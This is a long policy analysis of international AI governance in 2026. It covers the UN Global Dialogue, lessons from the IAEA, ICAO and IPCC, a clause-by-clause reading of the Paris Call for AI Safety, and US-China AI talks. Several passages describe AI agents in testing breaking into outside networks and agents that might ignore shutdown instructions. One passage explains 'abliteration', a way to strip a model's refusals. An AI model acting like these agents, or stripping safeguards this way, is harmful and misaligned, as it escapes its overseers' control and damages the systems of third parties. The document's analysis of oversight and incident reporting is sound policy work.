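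The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The General Assembly launched it in September 2025, the day after Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the launch session as a chance for delegates to state their views. The first full Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together 170 countries and ended with a co-chairs' summary rather than an agreement. The next is in May 2027.

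Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the safety discussions in Geneva, say the scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no formal procedure for bringing the panel's evidence into the diplomats' negotiations. They want to create one before May, along with a common baseline for safety drawn from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments. They also propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to take part, and small trials in which regulators from several countries test systems together.

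All of this would cost little and could start at once. It would also be a good foundation for standards, because a body that already includes 170 countries does not need to spend years recruiting members. But it would not supply the other two powers in the September call. A larger and better-informed Dialogue would still meet only once a year, far too rarely to respond to a particular dangerous model.

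### What existing institutions can teach

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted proposals for new bodies into seven kinds by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. This is more useful than asking for "an IAEA for AI", because people who use that phrase often mean different functions. Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) made a similar division in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, and warned that some functions might be hard to combine in one organisation.

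**Scientific assessment.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews existing research rather than doing its own. Scientists write the reports, and governments approve the summary line by line. This process is slow and sometimes weakens the wording, but governments can't easily dismiss findings they have approved. Governments could also use the findings in negotiations. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, and countries adopted a climate convention two years later.

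The UN's AI panel already does a version of this job, but it will struggle to get evidence, because much of what matters is held inside the companies that build AI. Climate scientists don't need an oil company's permission to measure the atmosphere. A full IPCC assessment also takes five to seven years, while the hacking ability of AI models doubles within months. An AI assessment on that schedule would be out of date by the time it was published, so short briefs like the one in September are a better fit.

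The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for verification. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count and measure it. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material they need to detect. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

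For AI, inspectors could visit data centres, check what a company is training and confirm that it has run the tests it promised. But a trained model is harder to control than plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and detectable with instruments. Anyone with access to the model file can copy it in minutes, and outside inspectors can't tell from the file how dangerous the model is. They could count advanced chips instead, although countries have not yet tried this under any treaty.

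The political obstacles to AI inspections are greater than the technical ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept the same inspections as other countries. The equivalent countries in AI are the United States and China, where inspections would be most needed. An AI agency that closely followed the nuclear model would require full inspections only of other countries, such as Norway.

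**Certification of national regulators.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) suggests an approach that needs fewer inspectors. An international body would audit whether a country has adequate AI rules and a regulator able to enforce them, rather than examine models or companies itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities in a similar way. Participating countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from countries without a certificate, and might also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

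Aviation shows how this can work without an international police force. In 2015, ICAO publicly flagged serious safety concerns about Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered its own rating of Thai oversight. Thailand reformed its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. ICAO only published its judgement, and other countries imposed the penalties. These worked because airlines need a country's permission to fly there.

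An airline has to land its planes in a country to serve it, but people can use an AI model over the internet. American developers also have a huge market at home, so losing access to smaller countries would hurt them less than it hurt Thai airlines. The import ban is also hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether other members would have to turn away a German car if its maker had used an uncertified model to write some of its software. A narrower penalty, such as barring uncertified models from public contracts and critical infrastructure, would be easier to apply. It could start with the countries that signed in September, which makes certification the best fit for a coalition that lacks the main AI powers.

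**Joint research.** The European physics laboratory CERN, founded in 1954, lets countries share a machine that none of them wanted to pay for alone. A similar laboratory for AI could study how to keep advanced models under control, or build a powerful model under public ownership. It would give researchers from smaller countries the access the leaders asked for.

CERN's founders had no commercial competitors, and the laboratory does no military work and publishes its results. Advanced AI, by contrast, is commercial, has military uses, and produces some findings that would be dangerous to publish. Cost is another problem, since CERN spends well over a billion dollars a year, while Amazon alone made more than $100 billion in capital investments in 2025. Ho and colleagues concluded that a joint safety project would be practical only if the leading developers let it use their models, and they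 worried that it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

**A body led by the United States.** Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found substantial agreement among them. All three want independent testers to examine frontier models before release, and a single US-led body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to models that are too dangerous. They disagree mainly about how much power Washington should have. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a release.

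An American agency would have the great advantage of jurisdiction. If Congress gave it the power, it could stop OpenAI or Anthropic, which no UN body could do. Other countries have also accepted American safety certificates before. For decades, most relied heavily on the FAA's approval of Boeing aircraft.

That trust broke down in March 2019, after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in five months. China grounded the plane the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA did. They could because each had kept its own authority over aircraft in its airspace. A government that relied on an American certificate for AI would similarly need people who can test a model and a law that lets them restrict it. The September dispute over British testing suggests that allies could not count on early access. China would be even less likely to accept an American certificate.

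Carney has proposed something looser, a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Zeff and colleagues give few details, but the name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The G20 set up that board in 2009. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. Central banks and finance ministries agree on standards there, apply them at home and review one another's work. A similar board for AI could start almost as quickly as the September call did, and Britain's G20 presidency would be an obvious opportunity. However, the Financial Stability Board depends on US membership, and the G20 created it after a financial crisis that had already cost every member a great deal.

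### If a model crossed a threshold

The power to convene states is the newest part of the September call. OpenAI flagged Astra as a possible Critical hacking risk on 7 August and released it on 3 September. The case shows what using this power would have involved if the institution had existed by then, with the 32 states as members and the United States outside.

Somebody has to report the danger, and although OpenAI did so voluntarily, another company might not. The leaders' request for shared incident reports would not fill this gap, because a worrying test result is not an incident if nobody has been harmed. Global health rules are a better precedent. They require a country to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the country to respond. For AI,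 those sources could include outside evaluators, employees and other governments' institutes.

Someone would then have to confirm the report. Because companies' thresholds differ, the institution would need its own definition and a testing method precise enough for two institutes to get the same result. At first, institutes got different results even on school mathematics. The institution would also need access to the model. Without American cooperation, OpenAI could refuse access, or the White House could tell it to wait.

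Even if it were confirmed that a model had crossed a threshold, the members would have limited options. Only the United States could order OpenAI to stop training. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market under the AI Act, but that would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a hospital in Madrid. The Security Council could order binding measures, but the United States could veto them.

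The members could still protect themselves. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, governments would want to warn power companies and hospitals, fix the most exposed systems and get early access for the people who defend them. This is close to the secure channel that Altman asked for, and it requires no authority over OpenAI. Members could also jointly ask the company to delay, which would carry more weight than 32 separate letters. But convening states would work mainly as a warning system, and could hold back a model only if the company's home country joined.

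An invented rule shows how the pieces could fit together:

> A company that sells AI in a member country will tell the institution within 24 hours if it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a common threshold. Two national institutes will test the model within ten days. If the company or its government refuses access, the institution will treat the threshold as crossed. Members will meet within three days of the result and will receive the information they need to protect their systems. The company will not release the model until 14 days after the meeting. If it releases the model earlier, members will keep it out of public contracts and critical infrastructure for one year.

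| Question | The September 2026 call | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; it makes requests of companies, governments and UN members | Member governments and companies that sell AI in their countries |
| To do what? | Test models, share incident reports, explore an institution | Report, allow tests, meet, delay release |
| What triggers it? | Thresholds that nobody has yet defined | A company cannot rule out that its model has crossed a common threshold |
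| By when? | No date | 24 hours to report, ten days to test, three days to meet |
| Who checks? | Possibly the new institution | Two national institutes |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Loss of public contracts and critical infrastructure for one year |

With these deadlines, OpenAI would have reported Astra by 8 August, the institutes would have finished by 18 August, and members would have met by 21 August. The company could have released the model on 4 September, one day later than it did. The delay is small because OpenAI had already spent most of August on safeguards. A company that planned to release a model within a week would have to wait much longer.

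Sharing the information also has risks. News that a model can break into well-protected systems makes the model a target for thieves, and a rival government may respond by speeding up its own programme. The institution could tell all members what kind of danger to expect while giving the details of each software flaw only to the people who can fix it. Some members would resent the restriction, especially those who joined to get equal access.

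The WHO's response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa suggests another difficulty. The organization did not declare an international emergency until August 2014, nearly five months after publicly confirming the outbreak, partly because officials worried about the political and economic effects. An AI institution would face similar pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release. Fixed deadlines help because nobody has to decide whether a situation is serious enough to call a meeting.

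A rule under which a test result can trigger an international meeting gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, or to stop them before the answer is clear. The rule therefore works only alongside the mandatory testing that the leaders asked companies for. That testing depends on laws in the countries that did not sign.

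## The Paris Call of November 2026, clause by clause

In September 2026, leaders asked AI companies for safety tests and incident reports, but no company signed the request. On 9 November, companies and governments signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. In its firmest commitments, developers promise to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use, and governments promise to give whistleblowers a safe way to report. The promises on outside testing and incident alerts are much looser, and nothing in the text has a deadline.

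### The G7 groundwork

The signatories built partly on work by the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Its Hiroshima process began in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency. That October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The Paris Call includes two of these actions: publicly reporting what models can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents.

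In February 2025, the OECD added a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so readers can compare companies' claims but cannot tell whether they are true.

G7 leaders took up the subject again with heads of AI companies at the Evian summit in France. According to the Japanese prime minister's office, they held a working lunch on the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI on 17 June 2026. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair issued a statement on frontier AI safety that included a high-level expert group as an option.

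### Six countries or nine

Early press reports named the same six countries and ten companies as the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands published a different list.

| | Canada's list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
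| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

Canada noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that its page would change, so the three extra countries probably joined after Canada compiled its list. Nine is the better count because the Dutch list is newer and also comes from a signatory.

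Japan is the least certain of the nine. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed, though it may have relied on the first list. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) describes her speech without mentioning a signature. 10 Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention one either, but it came out the same afternoon. Neither Canada nor the Netherlands explains the difference over Sakana AI, a Tokyo company.

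About 50 people took part by video, according to Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), and many of them did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from both lists. Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed. Germany, which had backed the September call, is also absent, so at most four of the seven G7 members support the Paris Call.

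Some companies that signed may have promised little. Several duties apply only to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories did not define. Synthesia makes AI video and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so either could argue that those duties don't apply to it.

### Publishing results in a common format

The strength of each promise depends largely on its verb. A signatory that "commits to" something promises to do it, while one that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something only agrees that it is true or important, which requires no action.

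Under the first of the three main commitments, the signatories "are committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common standards and tools "would" support the framework, and a shared public repository "could" hold test protocols and results. The signatories do not say who will write the framework. The International Network of government institutes is the obvious choice, but the signatories only recognize the role it can play.

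They are more definite about publishing the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". A common format could prevent the kind of confusion that government institutes had over a mathematics test, if evaluators record their prompts and settings with the score.

However, a company that runs no evaluations has nothing to publish, and each signatory decides which findings are sensitive. A company could withhold everything about a biology test, although publishing the test's name and whether the model passed would usually be safe. Britain's institute also keeps the details of its tests secret, so the public repository would suit general methods and retired tests better than tests in use.

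The bigger omission is a shared limit on risk. Two companies could run the same hacking test, get the same score and publish it in the same format, and both would have kept the promise even if one released its model and the other withheld its own.

### What "where appropriate" does to outside testing

In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories first promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognized, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on the country. Where a standard is already law, companies have to follow it anyway. Where it is only guidance, signatories have now promised to treat it as binding, and where there is no standard, they have nothing to comply with.

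Developers then commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, with no exceptions. But their promise to support independent evaluators applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then again only "as appropriate", and it must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Proportionality is sensible, because a small update to a weak model does not need a month of testing. But "where appropriate" lets the developer decide whether outside testing happens at all. The last qualification may be the most damaging, because a company that has never let outsiders test its models can argue that this is its existing practice.

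The clause would change little. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the model to Britain's institute. If the Paris Call had already existed, Anthropic could have said that British testing was not appropriate for a launch limited to approved partners, and no one would have had the authority to overrule it.

Drafters could fix most of this by deleting words. If developers simply promised to support independent evaluation in proportion to the risk, a company with a dangerous model could not choose to have no evaluation. The drafters would still need to specify when testing takes place, because the Paris Call does not require access before release.

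Governments promised even less about liability. They "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. For example, an AI agent made by a Californian company might disable a hospital's computers in Rotterdam while working for a German customer. No government has promised to settle whether the hospital should sue the developer or the customer, or in which country.

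### Shutdown mechanisms inside the laboratory

The developers' strongest promise is to have "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". It is not qualified by "where appropriate". It also covers training and a company's own use of its models, which matters because the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were being tested at the time.

The developers promised to have a mechanism but did not commit to using it. They did not say what event would require a shutdown, who could order one, how fast it had to happen or who would approve a restart. They also listed restrictions and pauses as examples, so a company could keep the promise by limiting an agent's internet access while leaving the agent running.

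"Within their control" sets another limit. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop stolen copies or copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Malicious code that an agent has planted on somebody else's computer can also keep running after the developer switches off the model.

A useful mechanism also has to work without the model's cooperation. An instruction to stop is weak protection because the agent may ignore it, whereas cutting the agent's access to computing power or the network does not depend on its compliance. Companies could show that their mechanism works by holding regular drills and publishing how long each shutdown took. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts would be a reasonable starting point for a common time limit.

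The developers only acknowledge a risk from open-weight models. They name "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. A user compares the model's internal activity when it refuses and when it complies, finds the pattern linked to refusal, and alters the model to suppress it. This is much cheaper than training a new model. The developers want to address the risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they do not promise to test, before releasing a model's weights, how easily someone could strip its safeguards. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models, which may help explain the mild wording.

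In the passage on internal governance, developers "recognize the importance" that governance "must mandate" real-time monitoring, internal attempts to break safeguards, and reporting lines that protect researchers. The word "must" has little effect here because developers only recognize the importance of these measures. They do commit to "working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, but a company could work on one for years without finishing.

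### Alerts and whistleblowers

Under the third commitment, signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alert systems essential. But on setting up an actual system, they only recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a government could do by holding one meeting and deciding that a mechanism would not help.

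The proposed sharing has a better scope than this wording suggests, covering serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm". A worrying test result could count as a precursor signal, so other governments might hear of a danger before it hurt anyone. The leaders in September had asked only for reports of serious incidents.

Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to provide confidential channels for employees and others to raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Some governments will have little new work to do. The European Commission opened an online channel for reports of AI Act breaches in November 2025, and France, Finland and the Netherlands could direct people to it.

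Protecting the person who reports is harder. An engineer in San Francisco might use a French channel to warn about a model. France can keep the engineer's name secret but has little power to stop an American employer from firing or suing them if the name comes out. Protection against retaliation has to come from American law. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to American authorities but does not clearly protect those who report to foreign ones.

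| Question | Publishing evaluations | Outside testing | Shutdown mechanisms | Incident alerts | Whistleblower channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | All signatories | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | All signatories | Governments |
| To do what? | Publish non-sensitive findings | Support independent evaluators, where appropriate | Be able to stop models they control | Explore a shared mechanism | Offer confidential channels |
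| What triggers it? | An evaluation | The developer's own judgment | Nothing; no rule on when to use the mechanism | Nothing; "serious" incidents are undefined | A reasonable concern about systemic risk |
| By when? | No date | No date | No date | No date | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody | National authorities, if they have a standard | National authorities, if they have a standard | Nobody | Nobody |
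| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### How a serious incident would travel

A hypothetical incident shows what an alert system would have to do. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, staff at a signatory company in California discover that an agent in testing has entered a Dutch hospital's network and collected passwords for a Canadian company that supplies the hospital. They shut the model down half an hour later. The Paris Call covers the shutdown, since the company promised to have a way to do it.

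The company then has to decide whether the incident is serious. The signatories see value in agreeing on a classification but do not have one, and existing laws differ. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents and counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If no patient is harmed, the company might have to report the incident to the AI Office by Saturday but not to California under SB 53's loss-of-control provision.

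The hospital may be the first to report the break-in. EU cybersecurity law requires operators of essential services to warn national authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The signatories want to build on this and other existing arrangements. But the hospital may not know that an AI agent was responsible, so other countries would not learn from its warning what kind of agent to look for.

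Next, someone has to warn Canada, and the Paris Call does not specify who. The Dutch government or the company could do it. Britain might pass on the news if it heard, because it agreed in October to share information on frontier AI risks with Canada, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But arrangements between pairs of countries become unwieldy as the number of countries grows. Nine countries would need 36 arrangements for each to reach all the others directly, and 32 countries would need 496. With one shared contact point, nine countries would need only nine.

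Other developers should also be warned, since their agents may be able to escape in the same way. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have had an agreement to share information since 2025. Using it would bring the warning to Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. The warning would not reach Chinese developers this way, and any incident channel between the United States and China would be separate.

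Finally, the company wants to restart the agent. No one outside the company has to approve this. The promise to publish results covers evaluations but not incident investigations, so other governments might never learn what went wrong.

Nuclear accidents led to a better reporting system. In April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl disaster only after instruments in Sweden detected the fallout. By that September, countries had agreed on a convention that requires a state to notify others without delay, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could affect them. It entered into force a month later. In 1990, the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency added a seven-level scale so that officials and the public could quickly understand how serious an event was.

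AI needs such a duty even more, because no instrument in Sweden can detect an incident inside a Californian laboratory. On a simple scale, an agent that breaks a rule inside its test environment might be level 1, one that enters an outside system level 2, and one that disrupts an essential service level 3. Signatories could then require companies to report anything at level 2 or above to the shared contact point within 24 hours. The invented company would have to report by two o'clock on Tuesday morning, even if nobody had been hurt.

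### The case for a modest text

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call is weak because it has no deadlines and no shared risk limits, Stanciuc reported. Both points are correct, and they reinforce each other, because a company that can choose its own limit and timetable can hardly be late or in breach.

Macron described the result more generously. In the statement Stanciuc quotes, he said he had obtained commitments "from all" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and responsibility for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) also reported that participants had backed these priorities. But the American government took part without signing, and the testing clause is much weaker than a commitment to independent evaluation.

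The organisers argue for starting small because the text can lay foundations for later work. Companies and governments signed the same promises, and others can still join. The signatories also stressed "tangible and immediate results" and existing arrangements over new institutions. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have signed a strict text, and without them it would have covered very few of the most capable models.

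France has used this approach before. In November 2018, Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, another voluntary text for governments, companies and civil society. Microsoft, Google and Facebook supported it from the start, and the United States joined in 2021. This is good evidence that an open text can gain important supporters over time, although China and Russia have not joined. It is weaker evidence that the promises become firmer, because the 2018 call is still voluntary.

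The wording may have been disputed until the end. The Élysée and Dutch versions list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while Canada's version of 9 November leaves it out. None of the three main commitments mentions verification again.

The signatories did not schedule a meeting to review their progress. Britain could hold one in 2027, since 10 Downing Street says AI will be at the top of its G20 agenda, along with work on international standards. Takaichi also wants Japan to host an AI summit soon. Either government could ask each signatory to bring its first evaluation results in the common format, but someone would have to design that format first.

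## The United States and China: leaders' talks and the White House accord

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, but neither government signed the September call or the Paris Call. Their leaders have dealt with AI mainly in talks with each other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed on a government dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and the American side also reported a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. In September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six American companies. None of these agreements limits what either country may build.

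### What each government has confirmed

The first meeting was in Beijing in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. This partly revived an effort from May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. Specialists who reviewed the Beijing summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising its new channels for dialogue were.

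The talks produced more in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. Both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to that name. China's Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference could matter if one side later argues that it did not need to report an incident because the incident involved ordinary AI rather than "super intelligence".

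The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, which Xinhua published that day, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. The account contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions.

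Both come from American interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is weak evidence of an agreement, because an undefined guardrail doesn't rule anything out.

The military pledge is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions, a broader one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and a narrower one in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would allow software to pick every target in a drone attack, as long as a human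 commander ordered the attack.

China has made a similar promise before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their official accounts. Bessent's version would go further because it also covers conventional weapons, but it needs the same public confirmation from China. It would be very hard to check, since an enemy cannot tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the target.

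### Whether the dialogue met by November

The White House had said that the next exchange would take place by November 2026. The first was in September, when officials discussed AI during trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried by Yicai. On 8 October, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the journalist to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported.

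EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks. Neither appears to have announced a session since. They could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, because Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, which is work for specialists.

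The AI talks have so far been part of the trade negotiations, with the Treasury in charge on the American side. This helps because senior officials already meet regularly and have the leaders' attention. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. In addition, the people who know how to test a model work at CAISI, the American testing institute, rather than at the Treasury.

### What earlier hotlines did

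In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have compared the incident channel with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was actually a direct teleprinter link. The two governments set it up in 1963 because an important letter from the Soviet leader had taken about half a day to reach President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They chose text because it can be translated properly and lets a leader think before replying.

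The link made messages faster, but neither side had to send any. An agreement in September 1971 required each country to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches. In 1987, the two governments agreed to open permanently staffed centres in both capitals. A year later, they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down.

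The AI channel is still near the 1963 stage. According to EconoTimes, the two governments have not said publicly who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent did say that each country would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the September summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

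Rivals tend to accept such channels before they accept limits, because a warning system requires few concessions. The 1971 agreement did not require the Soviet Union or the United States to give up any missiles or let inspectors in. Each gained even if it distrusted the other completely, since neither wanted to start a war by mistake. The first treaty limiting their long-range missiles followed eight months later, but the two sides had been negotiating it since 1969, so the warning system may have been a by-product of those talks rather than their cause.

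Trump's position in September fits this pattern. He agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he told reporters a few days after Xi left.

Military channels between the United States and China have failed at a time of high tension, when both countries needed them most. China cut off several military contacts in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call requested by the US defence secretary. The contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, a result that the Carnegie Endowment (2023) ranked among the most successful for the White House. In September 2026, the two governments also agreed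 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

A warning must also get to the right people. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

### What an AI alert would have to contain

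Suppose an AI agent in testing at an American company breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The engineers who find it see an attack from American servers and cannot tell whether a company has lost control of a test or an intelligence agency is preparing to cut the power. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading. He argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

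If the American side said only "this was an accident", it would not help much, because a government whose spies had been caught might say the same. The American side would need to add details that the engineers could check, such as the addresses of the servers the agent used and the times when it got in and when the company shut it down. If the addresses match the supplier's own records and the activity stops at the stated time, the explanation becomes more believable, but it is still not proven, since an intelligence agency could also stop at the time it had given.

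However, sharing details is risky. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, an honest alert might reveal that flaw to a rival's hackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. When reporting an incident, the sender could name the affected network and explain how to remove the agent, but withhold the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it.

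The American government also has to learn of the incident before it can warn anyone. In the Cold War, both governments owned the weapons they reported on, but private companies run nearly all frontier models. A channel between Washington and Beijing will therefore be no faster than companies' reports to their own governments. The OpenAI agent's June 2026 break-in at the Australian health-statistics service was publicly disclosed about three months later.

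Open-weight models also pose a problem, because Bessent described alerts about a country's own models. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about the attack. The American government would find out first, but would have no duty to report an incident involving another country's model. A better rule would require either country to warn the other when it discovers a serious incident that could affect them, whoever built the model.

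### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump and the heads of six leading American AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers more of the leading American developers than the Paris Call, which only two of the six companies signed six weeks later.

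The accord sets out four voluntary steps, three of which Rugaber and colleagues describe. Each company is to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether those controls work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Fourth, the companies said they would work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such break-ins by their own agents earlier in the year.

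This arrangement closely resembles the way American companies check their accounts. A listed company has internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that deals with the auditor. But accountants largely policed themselves until Enron and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. In 2002, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI accord has no inspector of auditors, no penalties and no equivalent of accounting standards. Without such standards, an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is bad.

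External audits would still be an improvement. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but most of the frameworks that followed did not include even internal audits. The accord would be much more useful if the companies published the auditors' conclusions, because investors and governments could then see which companies' controls had failed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He argued mainly that the United States was leading a race with China that would have no second place, and that limits would stifle a technology bigger than the industrial revolution. The administration could also cite OpenAI, which had halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns. The text leaves room for firmer rules later, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Shri Narayanan,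 an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

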